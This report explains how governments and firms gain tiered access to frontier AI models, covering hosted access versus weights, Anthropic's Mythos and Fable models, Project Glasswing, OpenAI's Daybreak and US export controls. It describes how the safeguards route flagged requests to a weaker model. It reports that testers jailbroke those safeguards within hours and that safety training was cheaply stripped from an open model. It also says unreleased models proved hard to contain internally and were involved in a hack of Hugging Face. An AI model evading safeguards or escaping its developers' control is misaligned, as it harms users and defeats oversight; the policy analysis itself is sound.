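# Government access to frontier AI models: secure, tiered access for public bodies and strategic firms

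## What it means to have access to a frontier AI model

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies make them, nearly all in the United States or China. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls those two countries producer states and all others, to varying degrees, dependent states. Governments of both kinds want the models for their own offices and for the banks, power grids and telecoms networks whose failure would hurt the whole country. How much they gain depends on the kind of access they get. A ministry with a chatbot subscription and an intelligence agency with a copy of the model on its own classified network both have access, but only the agency could keep using the model against the wishes of the company that built it.

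### Weights, hosting and safeguards

Training produces a model's weights, a very large file of numbers. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. Everyone else relies on hosted access, which means sending requests over a network to someone who has the file and getting answers back. Most AI users have only ever had hosted access.

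The host of a model can monitor and limit its use, investigate abuse, cut off users, update the safeguards and retire the model (Toh and Jain, 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*). It can do none of this to a copy that somebody has already downloaded. This control helps a government when a developer uses it to cut off a criminal, but the developer, or the state whose law binds it, can also cut off a ministry.

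Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) named the practice of letting people use a model while its developer keeps the weights. OpenAI's GPT-3 was the main example at the time. Shevlane compared the practice to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building, and argued for it partly because a developer can withdraw a service but cannot take back published weights. The chapter also answered the objection that this centralises power in developers' hands by saying that governments or independent bodies could set the terms.

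Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Some are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse. Others are filters on inputs and outputs and monitoring of user activity, which exist only where somebody hosts the model and keeps them running. Trained refusals offer weak protection once a user has the weights. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older open model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing.

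### Mythos and Fable

Until 2026, access to frontier models was mostly a matter for specialists, since the best models went on general sale and governments could buy them like anyone else. That changed on 7 April 2026, when the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to sell it to the public because of its skill at breaking into software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it could find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's own makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In outside tests, it became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that the testers thought would take an expert more than ten hours. However, it failed on a second simulation, of industrial control equipment, and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (a sealed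 environment for running untrusted programs).

A tool that finds software flaws is equally useful for patching and exploiting them. Anthropic therefore gave the model to a dozen American technology companies and about forty other organisations, for defensive work only, under a programme called Project Glasswing. No law required this, and a footnote in the system card states that the company's own safety policy didn't either. A private firm had decided who should get a head start in securing the world's software, and most governments were not included. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* cites a Politico survey of eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's, the BSI, confirmed that it had opened talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had already tested it and published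 an assessment.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a newer model under two names, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The two have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5 is for the public and has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 is for vetted partners and has some of those safeguards turned off. The names have caused a lot of confusion. For example, the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* wrongly describes Fable as a smaller and less powerful model than Mythos. The mistake is understandable, because when a user asks Fable 5 to attack a piece of software, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on these requests.

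The switch happens in two stages. A small detector called a probe screens the model's internal activity on all traffic. When the probe flags something, a separate language model examines the conversation, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block it. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker model then takes over and the user sees a notice. Software developers who connect to the model directly get a refusal unless they have set up the fallback. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning 41 known browser flaws into working attacks, these safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. However, within a few hours AISI's testers found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get past the safeguards, that worked for single questions about hacking. About two days later they had extended it to some multi-step attacks, though not reliably to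 complete ones.

The label "Mythos 5" is slightly ambiguous. Anthropic used it at launch for the version with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and then also for a planned version for biologists, with the biology safeguards lifted and the cybersecurity ones still on. The same announcement elsewhere calls this planned version Fable 5. It is best to read "Mythos" as meaning that some safeguards are off, and to check which. Versions 5.1 and 5.2 followed. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that the current pair, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, are again a single underlying model. Mythos Preview, an earlier model, has no public counterpart.

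### Five forms of access

The forms below run in rising order of the power they give the user.

| Form | What the user can do | What the provider can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Public service | Use the model with all safeguards on | See requests, change the model or its safeguards, close the account |
| Early access | Use the model before general release | All of the above |
| Reduced safeguards | Get help with work that the public version blocks | See requests, restore the safeguards, end the access |
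| Dedicated copy in a secure environment | Run sensitive work out of the provider's sight | Withhold newer versions; little else once the copy is running |
| Possession of the weights | Run, retrain, copy or strip the model indefinitely | Nothing, as far as that copy is concerned |

A government department using the public service is a customer like any other. *Claude Fable 5.2*, published by Anthropic, lists the model's price as $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, where a token is a fragment of a word. By default, the company keeps all traffic for 30 days to check for misuse. It has announced a system that would run those checks on data stored with the customer instead, but this is not yet available. The customer must also accept any changes the provider makes. When Fable 5 launched, its filters sent most biology and chemistry questions to a weaker model, whatever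 their purpose. This would have made it a poor tool for a public health laboratory, though Anthropic later loosened the filters. The service can also stop altogether, as it did for every user in June 2026 after an order from the US government.

Early access gives the user a head start, but it does not reduce what the provider sees and controls, and the early version may be unfinished. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months passed between the restricted release of Mythos Preview and the public release of a model in the same class. Anthropic's terms restricted the chosen partners to cybersecurity, so they gained no head start in other kinds of work. Their lead in cybersecurity continued after the public release because the public model's cybersecurity ability was blocked.

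Lifting the safeguards is separate from giving early access, although in April the two came together. A vetted security team that gets Mythos 5.2 today gets it no earlier than the public, since Fable 5.2 is the same model, but the team gets answers that the public does not. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 with its safeguards off averaged 10.75 of 16 possible points, against 5.56 for Opus 4.8, which is roughly what a Fable user would be working with. The provider loses very little of its ability to monitor use. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic used probes to monitor three levels of activity: ordinary searches for flaws, writing exploits, and activities with almost no innocent use, such as building computer worms. It blocked none of them, so that defenders could do their work.

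A dedicated copy shifts control from the provider towards the customer. The model runs in an environment that the customer controls or trusts, such as a classified network, cut off from the provider's ordinary systems. Amodei (2026) said in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic, which Amodei heads, was the first frontier company to put its models on US classified networks and in the National Laboratories, and the first to build custom models for national security customers. The company's control over its models after deployment became a point of dispute in court. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told a federal appeals court in a filing that, once the Pentagon has deployed its models, it cannot see them, has no technical means of controlling them and has no kill switch. Anthropic had an interest in making this claim because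 the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk, but by late August the government no longer disputed it.

Having a copy like this is still some way short of ownership. Shevlane describes controls that a developer can build into software running on someone else's machines, such as licence keys that expire or weights that work properly only with a secret key stored in trusted hardware, but judges them less secure than control over a hosted service. The provider probably has a stronger hold through its ability to withhold the next model, since a copy that was at the frontier in spring may be well behind it by winter.

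Someone who holds the weights has none of these worries. They can run the model offline, retrain it, remove its safeguards and pass it on, all without the developer's knowledge. They also have to find the machines and the staff, and no safety update reaches them unless they install it. The larger drawback is that the leading American developers do not publish the weights of their best models, so a government that wants to hold weights mostly has to choose among open-weight models, which anyone can download. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise a joint British and American assessment from July 2026, in which Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models, was weaker at cyberattacks than the leading closed models. It gained full control of the target in none of ExploitBench's 41 cases, while the most capable closed models averaged about twenty. On a simulated corporate network of 32 steps, it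 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have seen those scores.

### Three purposes

An agency may want a frontier model for public work such as drafting, analysis, writing software and handling cases. It then needs a service that is reliable, confidential and affordable. The ordinary safeguards rarely interfere with this work. By Anthropic's count, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions at launch never triggered the safeguards' fallback.

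Using a frontier model to find and fix one's own security flaws is most valuable before attackers have a comparable model. This work requires a model with reduced safeguards, because a request to find an exploitable flaw in code looks much the same whether or not the person asking owns the code.

Evaluators need access to a model before its release to learn how dangerous it is and how easily its safeguards break. They need the safeguards off to measure what the model can do, and on to try to get around them. In June, Anthropic gave AISI early versions of Mythos 5 for the capability tests and the final safeguards of Fable 5 for the safeguard tests. These tests produce findings for the developer and the government, but they do not fix vulnerabilities in government systems.

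In April 2026, access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview varied widely within the US government. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was a natural user because it helps to protect everything from banks to power plants. Two weeks after the launch it had no access, according to two people cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026); Anthropic had only briefed it on what the model could do. Meanwhile, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's evaluator, was reportedly testing the model, and the National Security Agency was using it. CAISI's access didn't help CISA, because CAISI was in a different department and had access for a different purpose. The Treasury and the White House's cyber director were each still negotiating with Anthropic over access for civilian agencies. A bank told in April that "the government has access" would have been correctly informed,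 but it would not have known whether CISA, its main source of security advice, had ever used the model. By July, CISA was using Mythos to scan government code for bugs, according to three unnamed people cited in Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026).

### Who should decide

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, quoted by The Decoder, found it deeply concerning that companies rather than regulators were settling such questions. There are four main positions on who should settle them. One is that developers should choose and vet their own users, since they know best what a model can do and can monitor its use. Another is that the producing state should decide, because a model that can break into foreign or domestic networks is a matter of national security. A third is that dependent states should negotiate guaranteed access, on terms that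 neither a company nor its government can suddenly withdraw. The last is that states should run the models they depend on, on computers they control, even if that means accepting a weaker model.

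## The view that developers should choose and vet the users

Supporters of company control argue that the developer sees a model's abilities first and, as the host, can act without waiting for a regulator. Anthropic's staff and many of its first partners had been using Mythos Preview to hunt for software flaws for weeks before the company announced it in April, and few others could have judged what the model was capable of. Supporters add that time is short. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that within six to twelve months many other developers would have models of the same class, and that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. If that is right, every month spent arguing about who should qualify for access shortens the defenders' head start.

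### Differential access

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, made the general argument ten months before Glasswing. It calls the strategy differential access, which means shaping who can use a model's hacking skills so that defenders gain more than attackers. It criticises developers for restricting capabilities based mainly on how they might be misused, without asking whether important defenders could use them safely. Attackers can still get similar capabilities by using open models just behind the frontier, stealing a model or, if they work for a large state, building one. Defenders who keep to the rules fall behind, and the report calls the resulting gap an "offensive overhang".

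The framework gives developers three options. It says they should promote access to low-risk capabilities, by opening the model to everyone or subsidising its use. They should manage access to riskier ones, with identity checks and tiers of users. They should deny access by default to the most dangerous, such as those that would give a criminal gang the hacking power of a state, and admit only a few defenders. To choose, a developer can rate the model on a scale from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the level of a well-resourced state), based on AISI's work. The model's rating is its highest score in any area, so one that scores 2 at one kind of task and 5 at another counts as a 5.

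The developer then ranks applicants by maturity (how well they can use the model and protect it from theft) and criticality (how much harm an attack on them would cause). A sample scheme puts makers of operating systems and security products in the top tier, with minimal safeguards. Smaller security vendors and independent researchers come next, and could use the model to prove that a flaw is exploitable but not to plan an attack on a named target. Everyone else gets the public version. Water utilities, schools and hospitals fit this scheme badly because they are highly critical but often can't afford basic security tools. The report concedes that tiers could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders, and recommends favouring suppliers whose work protects many other organisations.

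These arguments support selecting users, but they don't show that the developer should do the selecting. In one of the report's four worked examples, the model's operator could be a government. The argument for letting the developer choose is based on its knowledge and speed, which Anthropic and OpenAI have now had most of a year to demonstrate.

### Project Glasswing

The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), names the dozen launch members: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic. The 40 or so others build or maintain critical software. The announcement offered a way to apply for Mythos Preview only to maintainers of open-source software, so others had to approach Anthropic themselves. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*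 (2026), organisations spent the next two months privately lobbying Anthropic.

Members could search their own code and open-source code for flaws, test compiled programs without seeing the source, and stage practice attacks on their systems. Their reporting duties were light. Anthropic expected them to share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and promised to publish results itself within 90 days. It also committed $100 million in usage credits. After using the credits, members paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, a little over three times what Fable 5.2 costs now.

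Anthropic published the first results on 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). About 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

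Anthropic had meanwhile scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The table shows what happened to the flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and then to the serious flaws that Anthropic reported.

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by human reviewers | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
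| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers (some without prior review) | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Anthropic gave several reasons for the last number. Maintainers customarily get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it, and they were still early in that period. Some patches also appear without announcement. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. By contrast, companies used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributed this largely to the companies working on their own code. Early access to a model that is better at finding flaws is therefore most useful to an organisation with engineers free to fix them.

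About five months after the launch, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of disclosures. The ledger marked 202 of 26,153 findings as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard gave 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity's employer sells vulnerability data, and the share fixed (0.8%) makes the project look worse than it was because no human had reviewed many of the 26,153 findings. These caveats don't readily explain the mismatch between Anthropic's two counts.

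Most of the benefit probably lies in what the partners fixed in their own products, but there is little public evidence about those fixes. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust data it would not release. Anthropic answers that details of an unpatched flaw help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold the details, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic's May update left out how many of the ten thousand flaws the partners had fixed.

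In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing, based in more than 15 countries and including suppliers of power, water, health care and communications. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also got access. In October, Anthropic announced that Glasswing members would move into the top tier of its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously relaxed safeguards only on Anthropic's less capable models.

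### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI admitted far more users but gave most of them less access. Its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February with automated identity checks. It later added higher tiers for people who could show that they worked in cyber defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI also gave CAISI and AISI a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to test. A successor followed on 7 May in a limited preview, announced in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). The same month OpenAI launched Daybreak, the brand that now covers the programme and its models. CyberScoop, a security news site, described Daybreak as a more open but still carefully gated rival to Mythos.

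In May, OpenAI also said it would extend GPT-5.5-Cyber to European businesses, governments, cybersecurity authorities and EU bodies such as the AI Office, Quartz (2026) reported. Deutsche Telekom, Telefónica and the bank BBVA were among the European companies that already had GPT-5.5, according to the business magazine Raconteur. The timing was embarrassing for Anthropic, which a week earlier had declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA about Mythos, reportedly because of short notice, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who runs OpenAI's work with governments, argued that AI developers alone should not determine what is safe. Even so, OpenAI offered the model as a preview for security teams that it vetted itself.

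In August, OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers. Blue gives defenders the company's general models without the filters that normally screen requests about hacking. Red adds models trained specially for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results from an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them. With Blue access the same model completed 2.0%, because it still had its trained refusals. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. A ministry with Blue access would get help with analysing malware or reviewing code, but very little with staging a realistic attack on its own network.

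Access to the newest models follows the same pattern. By November, according to OpenAI, Blue users got fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the standard safeguards on the stronger Astra still applied to everyone without Red access. GPT-6 Cyber required another approval beyond Red access.

### Checks, logs and removal

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the company's current rules. Its three tiers are Defense Access, Red Team Access for teams that attack systems with permission, and Specialized Access for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. OpenAI's rules are spread across a contract, support pages and announcements. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes OpenAI's checks on individuals.

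| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Photo ID and sometimes a live selfie; organisations also give their registration details, and prove their security work for the higher tiers | Government ID, a know-your-customer check and a physical security key for individuals; a separate process for organisations |
| Safeguards relaxed | Cybersecurity safeguards only, by tier | Blue removes filters on some models; Red adds models trained to refuse less |
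| Logging | Anthropic keeps data to look for misuse; some organisations have exemptions | OpenAI monitors use; customers must report suspected misuse |
| Removal | Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees violations | OpenAI may suspend access at its sole discretion, without refund |

Anthropic caps Red Team Access at 75 users and Specialized Access at 25. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds the cap, all of that organisation's workspaces lose the access until it is back within the limit. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though Red Team decisions were taking longer than that in the autumn. It sets no target for Specialized Access because it reviews each applicant with the US government.

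Public bodies can apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, and Anthropic lists separate evidence for government red teams. But an October version of the program gives reasons for refusal that bear directly on states. Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could force it to hand over its access. It also takes "a more cautious approach" to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. OpenAI, by contrast, counts defence and law enforcement organisations among its approved users. Its contract has a separate government track limited to defensive work for an approved government mission. The contract also requires customers to compensate OpenAI for third-party claims arising from their breaches, but exempts public bodies that cannot legally make such a promise.

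### Objections to private control

The choice of who gets the model first is a public matter, because when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, it protects millions of people who have never dealt with Anthropic. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI argues that private control should be permanent. Anthropic suggested at the launch that "in the medium term" an independent body with public and private members might be the ideal home for the work. Osborne's remark about developers suggests a similar view. In *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call both companies' programmes important but limited in scope, and want the US government to lead. The companies' best reply is that in April they had a dangerous model and no public body had a procedure ready. That reply was strong at the time, but in December both companies were still deciding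 who got access, with the US government involved in one of Anthropic's tiers.

The eleven outside partners named at the launch are all American. Anthropic argues that these firms write the software everyone else runs, so a German hospital using Windows benefits when Microsoft finds a flaw in it. This is true of shared software, but it doesn't help a national tax system or a regional supplier's control equipment, whose code no American firm has reason to examine. Anthropic has since added foreign members and promised more. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) describes the company's largest commitment, $1 billion in subsidised access and support for water utilities, local governments, small banks and similar defenders. It starts in the United States, with partner countries to follow. At the time of the announcement, about 2,000 organisations and workspaces had Daybreak access.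 Leicht, a policy writer, expects security concerns to keep narrowing the supply of top models for everyone outside the circle of US developers.

Both companies also offer indirect use of their models to people they would not admit. Since August, Anthropic's code-scanning product has let customers have Mythos 5 search their software for flaws. They receive the findings and suggested fixes, but cannot give the model instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the danger comes from direct access, where a malicious user can steer the model. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), security firms such as Accenture, IBM and Palo Alto Networks use the model on behalf of clients, who never get access to it. Using such a firm may well be better for a small water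 utility than having its own account, since the utility has nobody to operate the model, but it also makes the utility depend on another private company.

Applicants have little recourse. Anthropic lets a rejected organisation reapply after seven days and advises it to provide better evidence. OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed identity check or explain why it failed. This autumn OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. It apologised and invited those users to reapply, with no guarantee of success. Under the companies' published rules, a refused user keeps the public models and any lower tier already granted. That may be enough for a freelance researcher, but a national cybersecurity agency in the middle of an incident would need someone with the authority to reverse a mistake that day. Neither company's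 published rules provide for an independent appeal.

Critics also suspect the companies of profiting from scarcity. Axios observed in June that selective access let them keep dangerous skills away from attackers while still charging for them, at a time when both were considering going public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that in September OpenAI judged Astra's hacking ability "critical" and restricted the strongest part of it to trusted testers. Such a restriction also advertises the model. In their defence, the companies can point to their subsidies and to Anthropic's statement that hundreds of thousands of organisations will probably need these tools. The expansion since April also supports them, because a seller who wanted scarcity would hardly have extended access from 50 organisations to 200 and then opened applications to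 individuals. Their commercial interest is clearer in how they treat competitors. Both have warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed developers stand to gain from tighter scrutiny of them.

### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

A developer can also choose to give nobody access. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that many employees no longer believe their employers can safely release their most powerful models. Both companies have unreleased models far stronger than their public ones, and these have proved difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff think the problem is fixable, some would keep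 future frontier models for internal use only, and others would stop training new ones.

Anthropic already uses at least one model this way. In August it disclosed "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data and which it did not plan to release. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it routinely trains (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026), so it is weak evidence that Anthropic has a policy of withholding models.

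Internal use prevents customers from misusing a model, but it also removes the main reason for letting companies choose users, which was to give outside defenders a head start. *Asymmetry by Design* treats limiting access to developers and governments as the extreme form of denying by default. It warns that if an adversary steals such a model, defenders will be less prepared to respond. A model can also cause harm when only its maker uses it. According to Mills, unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could delay its releases.

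One compromise is for the developer to keep the model and share what the model finds. *Asymmetry by Design* describes a service in which a few operators use a highly capable model to attack clients' systems with permission, imitating a hostile state. A ministry could learn where its network is weak without using the model itself. But it would have to rely on the operators to decide which systems to test first and to report everything they find.

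## The view that the producing state should decide who gets access

US officials argue that the state should decide who gets access to frontier models because a developer may know what its model can do and still be a poor judge of who should have it. They regard the strongest models as security assets, which help the country that holds them and endanger it if a rival gets them. They also claim to know things that developers don't. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the US Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the government "makes its own independent assessments" of frontier models. Timing is also part of the case. When the administration asked OpenAI to stagger a release in June, it reportedly believed that the delay would let intelligence agencies find threats before hostile governments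 got the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026).

This view has some merit because an intelligence agency may know that a respectable-looking security firm works for a foreign army. Anthropic is unlikely to discover that from a photo ID and a company registration. But a state still needs a way to decide who gets access, and since 2024 the US government has tried several quite different methods.

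### The legal tools

The Biden administration chose a published rule, BIS's AI Diffusion rule of 13 January 2025. It required licences worldwide for exports of advanced chips and added new controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) describes. The weight controls applied only to closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and AI Models* explains that the rule sorted countries into three groups. The first was for trusted partners such as Australia, Canada, France, Germany and Japan, and the last was for adversaries such as China and Russia. Most countries were in the middle group, which faced caps on the chips they could buy. For models, the rule controlled only the weights,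 so a ministry in the middle group could have gone on using an American model over the network.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, which the new administration said had "stifled American innovation". This removed the only US list of AI models subject to export licensing and the only published statement of which allies the US trusted with them.

A second method was voluntary testing. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the parent body of CAISI, access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for publishing the results. The agreements gave the government's evaluators early knowledge of a model but no say over who else could use it.

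Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, went further. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking capabilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers. After testing, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to select "trusted partners" for early access.

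In the order's text, those 30 days come before release to the other trusted partners, although many summaries describe them as a review before public release. The government therefore gets the model before even the first banks and software companies. The order also makes the government a distributor by requiring CISA to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It provides no new money for this, and it does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model.

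Ten days later, Commerce imposed a licence requirement anyway, using an "is informed" letter under older export control law. In this type of confidential notice, BIS tells one company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, notes that Nvidia received such letters in 2025 about selling certain products to China. The June letter had no interagency review. Kessler told the House committee that such letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

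### The order of 12 June

On 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, with criminal and civil penalties for failing to comply. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the letter.

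The ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued the same day, announced that the company would disable both models for all customers. Anthropic's other models stayed available. Access by even one foreign national could have put the company in breach, and Anthropic later explained that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

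Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed that the bypass was serious. Officials blamed the company's response, and one told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had led to the controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Kessler would not confirm a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, and told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

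Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes at length. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, or to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic itself. The controls still applied to every other organisation, and nothing changed for Fable 5. Lutnick reserved the right to alter the list "at any time". The more dangerous version of the model returned first because its users were few and the government could name them.

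Accounts of the sequence of events disagree, so the table follows Anthropic's statements and Lutnick's letters. Some accounts put a single week between the two letters, and others confuse Mythos 5 with April's Mythos Preview. S&P Global reported in mid-July that BIS had only "partially reversed" the restriction, but Anthropic had stated on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls on both models. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Lutnick confirmed the change on X.

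| Date in 2026 | Mythos 5 (fewer safeguards) | Fable 5 (public version) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases it to selected Glasswing partners | Anthropic releases it to the public |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for any foreign national; Anthropic disables it for everyone | The same |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts a list of approved organisations | Still under control |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | Commerce lifts the controls |
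| 1 July | Anthropic announces that access is restored | Anthropic restores it worldwide |

Anthropic made concessions during those weeks. It trained a new filter against the technique in Amazon's report, though the filter also flagged more harmless coding requests. It promised designated government partners earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. It also promised prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, computing power for government testing and dedicated staff for joint research. Much of this built on work it was already doing with the government, but it made the promises while Commerce was deciding whether the company could sell its main product.

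The government also continued to influence access after the legal requirement ended. On 30 June, with the controls lifted, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on when the other Glasswing partners, domestic and foreign, could regain access to Mythos 5.

HSF Kramer also noticed that, while the models were offline, Anthropic revised its privacy policy to let it collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. Anthropic presumably did this so that it could comply with such an order. In June everyone lost access because the company couldn't tell Americans from foreigners. If it can next time, a similar order would cut off a hospital in Lyon but not one in Boston, and the US government would face much less pressure at home to reverse it.

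### The staged release of GPT-5.6

No one has reported that OpenAI received such a letter. On the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). It had already shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities. At the government's request, it released the three models in the series first to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were.

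TechSpot, citing The Information, reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff the administration would approve customers case by case, a stronger form of control. The request followed concerns at two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology. OpenAI's own wording fits either account, since a company can share a list with officials for information or for approval.

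OpenAI went along with the request but objected to the practice. It argued that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and "global partners who need them". It called the preview a short-term step towards a general release within weeks. By August, a public version of GPT-5.6 was available. The informal request had delayed a major product without any licence, published finding or legal order that a customer could challenge. It came while OpenAI's main competitor was still under export controls.

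### Gold Eagle and the unpublished framework

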